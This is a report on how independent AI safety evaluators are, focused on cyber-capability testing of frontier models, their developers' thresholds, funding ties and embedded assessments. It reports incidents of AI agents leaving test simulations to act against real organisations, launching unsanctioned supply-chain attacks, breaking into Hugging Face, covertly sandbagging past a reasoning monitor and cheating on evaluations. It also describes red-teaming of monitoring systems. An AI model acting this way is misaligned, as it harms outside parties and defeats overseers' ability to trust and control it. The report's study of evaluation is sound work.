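# Independence of AI Safety Evaluators: Conflicts of Interest in Testing Models Capable of Cyberattacks

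## What makes an evaluator of AI systems independent?

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. The model's developer, the company that trains and releases it, runs many of these tests itself. Commercial security firms, nonprofit research groups, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run others as outside evaluators. An outside evaluator is a separate organisation from the developer, but it is independent only to the extent that nobody with a stake in the result can influence what it tests, finds or reports.

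The degree matters a good deal for cyber evaluations, which measure a model's ability to find, exploit or chain weaknesses in computer systems.

### What a cyber evaluation measures

In the simplest test, a capture-the-flag task, the evaluator hides a piece of data (the "flag") in a target system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve it. Scoring is automatic, since the model either produces the flag or does not. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73% on expert-level tasks for the model, which its developer, Anthropic, announced in April 2026. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

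Each such task tests one skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines. Evaluators therefore also build cyber ranges, which AISI describes as simulated networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities arranged in a sequential attack chain. One AISI range has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Some evaluators also test models on real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes giving models off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. OpenAI's Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in that set, compared with 14% for the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

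Developers usually release models with classifiers, filters that block harmful cyber requests. An evaluator needs those filters off to measure a model's underlying ability. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute can disable them as a "trusted testing partner", and that it also gave models live internet access. OpenAI has said that the task in one such test was to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag, with some networks in scope and several named systems out of scope. AISI found that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents left the simulation and took action against real people and organisations. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to be selective about who tests a model with its filters off, separate from any wish to control the findings.

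A model's score depends heavily on how the test is set up. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps single-skill tasks at 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) to compare models over time, and acknowledges that the cap understates what they can do. On its ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit. The ranges can also make a model look more capable than it is, because they have no active defenders and setting off an alarm has no consequences. Someone has to choose the budget, the tools and the number of attempts, and then decide how to interpret 3 successes in 10. An interest in the result could affect any of these choices without anyone falsifying a number.

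Evaluation results can lead a developer to make choices that delay a model's release or reduce its sales. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes the usual sequence in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer adds safeguards, tests those, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release. GPT-6 Astra met OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites that result as the reason for stronger protections. Anthropic likewise says that it uses cyber evaluations to design safeguards and release models safely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can also keep a model in-house, or give a version with fewer guardrails only to certain customers.

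### Conflict of interest, in fact and in appearance

A financial interest is any gain or loss that depends on the result of the evaluation. This includes shares and fees, other business with the developer, the prospect of future work, and free access or computing credits. An evaluator has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest, financial or otherwise, could sway a judgement that ought to serve its primary interest, which is to give an accurate account of the model. The conflict exists even if the evaluator's judgement is never affected, so saying that an evaluator has one does not imply that it is dishonest.

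A developer can also benefit from a high score for dangerous capabilities, which may delay a launch but also advertises the product. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts the argument over Mythos Preview. Anthropic judged the model dangerous enough to launch an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, and sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating. An outside evaluator that raises money by warning about AI risk, or sells protection against it, may have a similar stake in alarming results.

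Financial auditing distinguishes two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact when outside influences do not affect its judgement, and independent in appearance when a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have no reason to doubt this. An accountant who owns shares in a client may still audit it honestly, and one with no visible ties may skew a conclusion to please a friend. Because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, rules mostly address appearance. They forbid auditors from owning shares in a client, whether or not the shares affect their judgement. Writers on AI have adopted the distinction. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, suggest public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes to avoid "either the appearance or the reality of conflict".

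### Who counts as a third party, and what an audit adds

Organisations that check products against standards classify assessors by their relation to the product. A first-party assessor is the maker, a second-party assessor is a buyer or user, and a third-party assessor neither makes the product nor has a user's interest in it. Under a strict reading of these definitions, a government agency that tests a model and also hopes to use it is a second party, and an investor in the developer does not fit clearly into any class.

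Writers on AI mostly use "third party" for anyone outside the developer, so the term is a poor guide to independence. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* credits third-party evaluation with "eliminating real or perceived conflicts", which seems too generous. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, agree that developers have a conflict when they develop, conduct or interpret tests of their own models, but add that outside organisations also have one if they depend on continued demand from developers. The Frontier Model Forum even counts extra help that a developer brings in during busy periods of testing as third-party work.

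First-party testing is still useful. One commenter in *Independent Evaluations*, published by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, argued that internal assessments create the logs and registers that outside auditors later need.

An audit is broader than an evaluation because it checks a company's practices and claims against a stated standard. A cyber evaluation might show that a model completes a simulated attack in three attempts out of ten. An audit might check whether the developer ran the tests it promised in its own policy, and whether the safeguards described in its system card (the document a developer publishes with a model) are in place. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that would gain from demand for audits, want auditors to see decision logs and interview staff for this purpose. An evaluation by itself does not certify a model as safe, and AISI,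 in its early lessons, thought the science was too young for that.

### Six controls

A single verdict of "independent" or "not independent" does not show where an evaluator is open to influence. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely dictate what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret the results. They trace this power to developers' control of data, logs and model access. It can be divided into six controls: who chooses the evaluator, who pays, who grants access, who sets scope and time, who controls publication, and who acts on the result.

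A developer that chooses its own evaluator can pass over the strict ones, and evaluators know it. Brundage and colleagues note that company choice of auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries. The choice can extend to individuals. When OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the company could in many cases approve each team member and select the staff they spoke to. (The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a conflict of interest in its own right.)

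Payment threatens an evaluator's independence most when the fee depends on the finding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, rules out such fees, ownership by developers, and other significant business with them. Even with a flat fee, an evaluator may want to please the developer in order to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they doubt that AI evaluators could easily stay under such a limit. A firm whose clients all pay the same amount would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and eleven to keep each below 10%. There are few developers at the frontier, so the firm would have to find much of its work elsewhere.

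For an unreleased model, access may matter more than money. Even a publicly funded body like AISI needs the developer's consent to test the model and turn off the classifiers. Brundage and colleagues describe how an evaluator that has received no fee may still soften or leave out a finding, because its access to the next model depends on good relations with the developer.

The scope and time allowed for testing limit what an evaluator can find. AISI's early lessons set out three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, standard tests with manual effort that take one to two weeks, and a full examination by human experts that can take several weeks. A developer that offers ten days has excluded the full examination without having to refuse it. An evaluator limited to capture-the-flag tasks cannot determine whether the model can carry out a whole attack.

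Editorial control is the right to decide what goes into a report and to publish it without the tested party's consent. An evaluator with this right can still let the developer correct factual errors, or withhold details that would help an attacker, as long as the evaluator has the final say on the conclusions. An evaluator that the developer does not pay may still lack this right. Kalkar and colleagues note that tests developers opt into can still come with limits on reporting.

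Finally, someone has to act on the result. Under voluntary frameworks that is the developer, who may release the model even if a sound evaluation produces unfavourable findings. This is a separate issue from the evaluator's own judgement, but it matters because the public will probably assume that a model that "passed independent testing" could have failed, and that failing would have had consequences.

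### The ties between evaluators and developers

The controls describe an arrangement. The people and organisations inside it also have ties, which can compromise an arrangement that looks clean on paper.

Shares in the developer are the most obvious financial tie. Brundage and colleagues distinguish direct holdings from indirect ones, such as units in a fund that owns the developer's stock, and would bar lead auditors from direct holdings in the company they audit. Former employees of a developer may be unable to sell their shares quickly, because many developers are private companies. Fees can also make an evaluator dependent on the developer, as described above. Other business, such as consulting or the sale of security services, can be worth more than the evaluation itself, which gives the developer another way to influence the evaluator. Free access and computing credits also have a cash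 value, even though they don't appear on an invoice.

Both past and prospective jobs can tie an evaluator to a developer. A former employee may feel loyalty to old colleagues, and a researcher who hopes to join the developer has a reason to please it. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, includes a check on employment, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also thinks the standard is too lenient about family and friends, and objects that an evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Donor ties are easy to overlook because a nonprofit can refuse every payment from developers and still depend on a foundation whose founder would lose money if a model failed its test.

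These ties call for different remedies. Rules can forbid shareholdings and require a waiting period between jobs. For friendships, which no rule can prevent in a field this small, the realistic options are disclosure and keeping the person off that evaluation. How much these ties or remedies change what evaluators report is an empirical question.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer about to release a model arranges two outside cyber evaluations, one by a commercial firm with full editorial control and the other by a nonprofit that accepts no payment.

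| Control | Paid firm | Unpaid nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The developer, from three bidders | The developer, by invitation |
| Who pays | The developer: $900,000, which is 30% of the firm's yearly revenue | A foundation |
| Who grants access | The developer, under a contract that guarantees eight weeks | The developer, which can close the account on any day |
| Who sets scope and time | Firm and developer agree on both in the contract | The nonprofit picks its tests; the developer allows two weeks |
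| Who controls publication | The firm | The nonprofit |
| Who acts on the result | The developer | The developer |

Suppose an evaluation firm has time for long runs on a simulated network, and the model, given a large token budget, takes over the network in four out of ten attempts. The firm could write that the model can seize a small corporate network unaided, or that it failed in most attempts. Both statements are true, and the developer can't remove either from the report. But the developer's contract provides 30% of the firm's revenue and is up for renewal in the spring, and the firm knows which statement the developer would prefer. Editorial control prevents the developer from changing the report, but it doesn't prevent the firm from being cautious when drafting it.

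The nonprofit has no revenue at risk and would be willing to publish the blunter sentence. In two weeks, however, it can complete only short runs, and the model never completes the attack in them. To learn more, it must ask for an extension from the company that can close its account, and it also wants to test the next model. It publishes an honest report of zero completions. If the founder of the foundation that funds it owns shares in the developer, the nonprofit's advantage in financial independence would also be smaller.

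So neither evaluator is independent on all six controls, and the remedy for one would not help the other. The firm would need to be paid from another source, and the nonprofit would need a guaranteed right of access.

An evaluator can be independent on every control and still badly underestimate a model. For example, a regulator might select and pay a university group with no ties to the developer, guarantee its access for as long as it needs, and promise to act on its public report. But the group has never built a cyber range. It gives the model poor tools and a small budget, sees no completed attacks, and reports that result.

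Both the Frontier Model Forum and Brundage and colleagues list competence as a requirement separate from independence. In practice the two requirements conflict, because many experts on frontier models hold shares in the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues warn that excluding all of these experts could leave too few qualified auditors. They suggest that recent employees of a developer might serve as subcontractors with a narrow technical task, under a lead auditor who holds no direct shares in the company. They concede that the lead auditor could be a front for the subcontractor who does the real work.

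## How do developers and their investors assess the cyberattack capabilities of their own models?

A frontier developer sets its own standard for what counts as a dangerous model, chooses the tests, runs most of them, interprets the results, and then sells the model. OpenAI published material at each of these stages for GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026, so readers can follow its decision from start to finish.

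### Writing the threshold and choosing the tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, bases the safeguards a model needs on its capabilities. Before Astra, OpenAI had rated none of its models above High for cyber capability. The next level is Critical, which a model reaches by meeting either of two conditions set out in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The first is that the model can, without human intervention, find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity in many real-world critical systems hardened with extra defences against intrusion. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

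This leaves a lot to judgement, including how many systems count as "many" and which defences make a target hardened. For each biology test, OpenAI compares the model's result with a set number, such as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no such numbers for the cyber tests, so two careful people could read the same results and disagree about whether Astra had crossed the threshold.

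OpenAI used four public benchmarks and two of its own. One public benchmark, ExploitBench, contains 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and must build a working attack. The grader checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the vulnerable code to running arbitrary code, and counts those the model achieves across five attempts. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

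OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different one from 2024 and used that to get in. The company therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. That set has 20 flaws, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model. Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had planted.

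The other benchmarks show a similar gap between the two models. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out how 262 compiled programs function without seeing their source code. Given four attempts at each, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol 68.7%. On Sandbox Bench, an internal benchmark that tests whether models can break into software inspired by OpenAI's own systems, Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one.

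The evidence closest to the Critical definition came from OpenAI's own security experts. They had Astra try to attack a hardened browser and the core of a hardened operating system, using source code, standard research tools and up to 64 subagents (further instances of the model working on parts of the task). The experts could intervene for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the build it attacked turned out to lack some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

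These runs are the hardest for outsiders to check. OpenAI has withheld the product names, configurations and methods because some systems may still be unpatched. That is a good reason, and any tester with the same findings would have to do something similar, but the public is left with only OpenAI's word for the strongest evidence behind the rating.

The developer also decides when a test is no longer useful. For Astra, OpenAI retired its older capture-the-flag set and another benchmark because models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum to be told apart. It changed the scoring of ExploitBench to match the public leaderboard more closely, which raised scores slightly, and replaced the public grader of a third benchmark after finding that it misjudged some answers. Higher scores are more likely to help a company advertise a capability than hide it. Each change has a sensible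 technical reason, and OpenAI disclosed them all, but readers can't directly compare these results with those in the previous system card.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, and said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model's capabilities. On 1 September OpenAI rated the model Critical and stated in the same post that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. It released the model and its system card on 3 September.

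The process took 27 days. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI has not published the full internal report that informed both, only a summary in the system card, so most of the detailed evidence became public on the day OpenAI released the model. An outside expert who thought the safeguards inadequate could have said so only once the release was under way.

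The rating did restrict what OpenAI sold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI first opened advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. When OpenAI asked for proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be used in practice, Astra completed 2.4% of the requests under its standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

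Security teams apply to Daybreak for access to the same capability that earned Astra its Critical rating and delayed its release. This makes it hard to say whether OpenAI had more to gain from a higher or a lower rating.

### Astra in the hands of outsiders

Irregular, a commercial security firm, is the only outside evaluator whose tests of Astra's cyber capability appear in the system card. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's suite of real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest. Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

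OpenAI's in-house experts, by contrast, reported successful attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. The disagreement matters because both conditions of the Critical threshold depend on whether a target counts as "hardened". It may have an innocent explanation. The targets may have differed, the two teams may define "hardened" differently, or OpenAI may have let Astra run for longer or with more subagents. In at least one case, the set-ups did differ. Irregular's browser exploit ran with the browser's content sandbox (the layer that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer) switched off, whereas OpenAI reports an attack that escaped the sandbox. OpenAI prints both findings in the system card without reconciling them.

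OpenAI rated its model as more dangerous than the published outside evidence required. Irregular's results alone would make a weaker case for a Critical rating. OpenAI's rating does not fit the expectation that self-assessment understates danger.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published no figure that settles the question. Its list of posts, whose newest entries date from late October 2026, includes no evaluation of the cyber capabilities of Astra or of Mythos 5, a later model in Anthropic's Mythos line. The list does include an examination of why Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people's systems depend on) during one of AISI's own tests. That examination provides evidence about the model's behavior in one incident, but it is a poor substitute for a success rate.

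AISI tested whether Astra would attack open-source projects outside its task by placing it in simulations of difficult cyber evaluations where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so Astra could not reach any real systems. It attacked such projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how much this affected the model's behavior.

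OpenAI had run its own test of the same general tendency, placing a tempting but forbidden target beside very hard tasks. It reported that Sol went after the target in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and concluded that Astra was far more likely than Sol to stay within its authorised scope. The system card's passage on AISI's simulations gives counts for Astra but not for earlier models. AISI published its own account on 28 September, 25 days after the release. It found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than previous OpenAI models.

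Both findings could be correct, since Astra may respect an explicit limit better than Sol did and also be quicker to assume permission when no limit is stated. But someone who relied on the system card at launch would have seen the comparison in which Astra did better and not the one in which it did worse, which came out later.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

There is more outside evidence about Mythos Preview's capabilities. Anthropic thought the model dangerous enough to start a large programme to secure critical software, and AISI's first evaluation supports the claim that it was a real advance. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step range, and on average it completed six more steps than the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

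AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The ranges also don't measure how well a model finds unknown flaws in widely used software, which is the danger that Anthropic's programme addresses. AISI's results are therefore consistent with Anthropic's view that models are becoming more capable of cyberattacks, but they leave the company's most alarming claim largely untested.

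The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version, which completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. AISI points out that a model's capabilities can jump between versions without a new release. A test of one version can therefore go out of date while the product keeps its name. Under voluntary arrangements, the developer decides which version the tester receives.

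AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same range, and the model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that the institute found the two models similarly capable and regards such skills as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. The newer Mythos version completed the range twice as often as GPT-5.5, but ten attempts each are too few to rank them. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

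| Model | Tester and test | Result | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | AISI, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts completed | Up to 100 million tokens; no active defenders |
| Mythos Preview, first version | AISI, Cooling Tower | Not completed | Model got stuck before the industrial section |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | AISI, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts completed | No active defenders |
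| Mythos Preview, newer version | AISI, Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts completed | No active defenders |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts completed | No active defenders |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular, real software and hardware | 86 of 226 challenges solved | No planted flaws; no success on fully hardened targets |

A shared test like this lets people compare models across companies, which the developers' own thresholds do not. It still can't confirm or refute a Critical rating, because OpenAI's definition of Critical concerns hardened systems and AISI's ranges have no defenders. AISI is building defended ranges, partly because its current ones are becoming too easy for the results to distinguish the strongest models from one another.

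### How much can a developer's own findings be trusted?

Developers do publish results that hurt them. Besides the Critical rating, OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, and some larger training runs for longer, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July 2026. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. These decisions suggest that OpenAI does not always interpret its own tests in favour of a launch.

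The Critical rating is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, for the commercial reason given above. OpenAI's disclosure about sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, is better evidence because it makes the product harder to trust and would not help to sell it. The company told Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, whereas it caught Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

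A high score on a cyber evaluation is usually stronger evidence than a low one, because a model can hide a skill it has but can't complete an attack beyond its ability. High scores can mislead too. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Still, a developer's announcement that its model is dangerous needs less checking than an announcement that the model falls just short of a threshold, because the second claim rests on weaker evidence and serves the developer's interest in a quick launch.

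Outsiders see only what the developer decides to release. OpenAI's disclosures show that it sometimes publishes bad news, but outsiders can't tell how much, if any, it withholds. The developer also controls the timing. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training, how the test with the planted target related to training, and that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. These corrections are useful, and the company dated them in a public change log, but they were not available to anyone deciding on 3 September whether to rely on the model.

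None of this suggests that OpenAI falsified anything. Its cyber tests look serious, it reported their weaknesses in some detail, and it published an outside result that is hard to reconcile with its own. But nobody in this arrangement has the power to ask for a different test, or for another month, before the launch.

### Shareholders and rivals as assessors

An investor in a developer shares its interest in the result, even though the two are formally separate. The clearest case is Microsoft, which held roughly 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 and sells its models through the Azure cloud service. In May 2026 AISI announced a partnership with Microsoft on evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards. AISI had expanded a similar research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and Google owns shares in Anthropic.

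These agreements make shareholders of two developers research partners of AISI, which tests those developers' models. The tie is worth disclosing, but it would bias an evaluation only if a partner could influence which tests AISI runs on those models or how it interprets the results, and a research agreement does not by itself give a partner that influence. Both shareholders also build their own models, so they have a second interest in how AISI tests, which would not always match their interest as shareholders.

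A developer can also own part of an evaluator. Scale AI, which became known for preparing training data for developers, also tests models and publishes rankings of them. In February 2025 it announced that the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI, had approved it as an outside evaluator. That June, Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work.

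After the purchase, Scale had an owner with a direct stake in how Meta's models compared with everyone else's. Its staff may well have kept testing as before, but a good result for a Meta model or a bad one for a competitor's would now invite suspicion. Rival developers also had a reason to avoid Scale, since an evaluator learns a great deal about an unreleased model by testing it. Scale's case shows why the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions rule out ownership by a developer, since a sale can end an evaluator's independence even if its methods stay the same.

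Developers have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published their findings in August. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse. It found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better overall. OpenAI tested, among other things, whether Anthropic's models made up facts. It found that they avoided many errors by refusing to answer, up to 70% of the time in some tests.

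A rival has the skill to run such tests, which many outside groups lack. It has no reason to flatter the developer, but it does have a reason to find fault. The exchange may have limited such fault-finding, since each company knew the other was preparing a report on its models, but the same knowledge could also have made both more lenient. Publishing both sets of results at least let readers compare the two companies' methods.

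The exchange did not measure whether either company's models could carry out a cyberattack. To do that properly, each company would have to give its competitor a version of its model with the cyber filters switched off.

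## How independent are the outside evaluators?

Specialist evaluators have no models of their own to promote, so they lack the conflict of interest that a developer's rivals and shareholders have. But many of them receive something of value from the companies they test.

### What evaluators receive from developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how much AI agents can do on their own and whether people could lose control of them. It probably has the fewest financial conflicts of interest of the well-known evaluators. It runs on donations, according to its website, and its standard policy is to take no payment from a developer for assessing it. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC (2026) compared this with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, but commitments can cover several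 years, so the comparison may exaggerate the growth.

METR accepts free API credits, which cover the cost of using a developer's models through a programming interface. In 2026 an attacker stole one of METR's keys and, over three weeks, used credits that a developer had granted for free and that were worth about $600,000, according to METR (2026).

With $71 million committed, METR could afford to buy credits, but developers don't sell access to unreleased models. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a METR disclosure acknowledging that receiving both benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies".

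The same disclosure covers personal ties. METR works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from some developers, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills it needs against potential bias. Disclosing such ties can make an evaluator look more compromised than one that has similar ties but doesn't disclose them.

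Other nonprofits make the same distinction between cash and API credits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI takes API credits from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. When these nonprofits say that a developer did not pay for their work, they mean that it gave them no cash.

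Irregular, the security firm that tested Astra's cyber capability, has to earn its revenue from clients. OpenAI has used the firm for some time, and in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) it named Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, among the outside testers of its o3 model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links to a report that traces incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to Irregular's misconfigured tests, so Meta and Anthropic have also had dealings with the firm. If the three developers supplied half of Irregular's revenue in equal shares, each would account for about 17%, more than the 10% or 15% limit used in other fields.

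In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test safeguards and assess whether its models act in line with human values. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it would fund the work directly because it was important and urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

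Accenture is so large that this fee is unlikely to be anywhere near 10% of its revenue, so the arrangement would pass a rule that limits only fees. Accenture's other business with Anthropic is the more serious conflict. As KPBS reported, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other firms, and neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. A critical report from Faculty could make those tools harder to sell. The AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions for embedded work rule out other significant business with the developer, so this arrangement appears to fail them unless the sales partnership is too small to count as significant.

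Goodfire makes tools for studying what happens inside a model. OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information relayed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But Goodfire may attract another offer of this size, and its owners would then have an interest in staying on good terms with the buyer.

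Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, has worked with OpenAI repeatedly. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two organisations have also done research together. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the nonprofit research group Transluce, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote AEF-1, a standard that applies to Transluce's own work.

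### AEF-1 and SecureBio's four days

AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. For instance, it says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. An evaluator that adopts the standard answers a list of questions about the conditions it worked under and its conflicts of interest.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, published such a disclosure for its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days for testing before the release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit, but then got only four business days (six calendar days, including a weekend). That is a fifth of the time often needed, according to AEF-1.

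Evaluators accept such terms because they have little to bargain with. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI capabilities, told KPBS that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said in the same report that the companies "have all the bargaining power". If an evaluator insists on more time, the developer may deny it access and can still release the model.

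AEF-1 can let readers see how little time an evaluator had, though it gives the evaluator no way to get more. Readers who know that SecureBio had four days can treat any reassuring result with caution. If a system card mentions an outside evaluation without saying how long it lasted, readers may trust the result more than they should.

SecureBio's case concerns biology, but cyber evaluators work towards the same launch date. OpenAI issued its warning about Astra on 7 August. Even an evaluator that got access to the model and started on the next working day would have had only 19 business days, counting launch day, which is one short of 20. Using all of them would have left OpenAI no time to act on the findings before launch.

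### The first evaluators to work inside developers

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, through an interface. In an embedded assessment, evaluators work at the developer, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. This lets them examine things they can't examine remotely, such as how the developer monitors the AI agents its staff use. It also gives the developer more to control, such as which rooms the evaluators may enter and which employees they may speak to.

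METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). One METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. During the same period, METR ran a separate exercise in which several developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used those models. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

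A similar pilot at OpenAI ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI, sent one researcher each. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff, but someone accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that stayed in the building. The pilots at both companies revealed weaknesses in the monitoring systems that the developers had not known about.

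The public learned of the OpenAI pilot only on 22 October. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose where it had done so, so readers can't tell whether anything important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

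### The Hugging Face investigation

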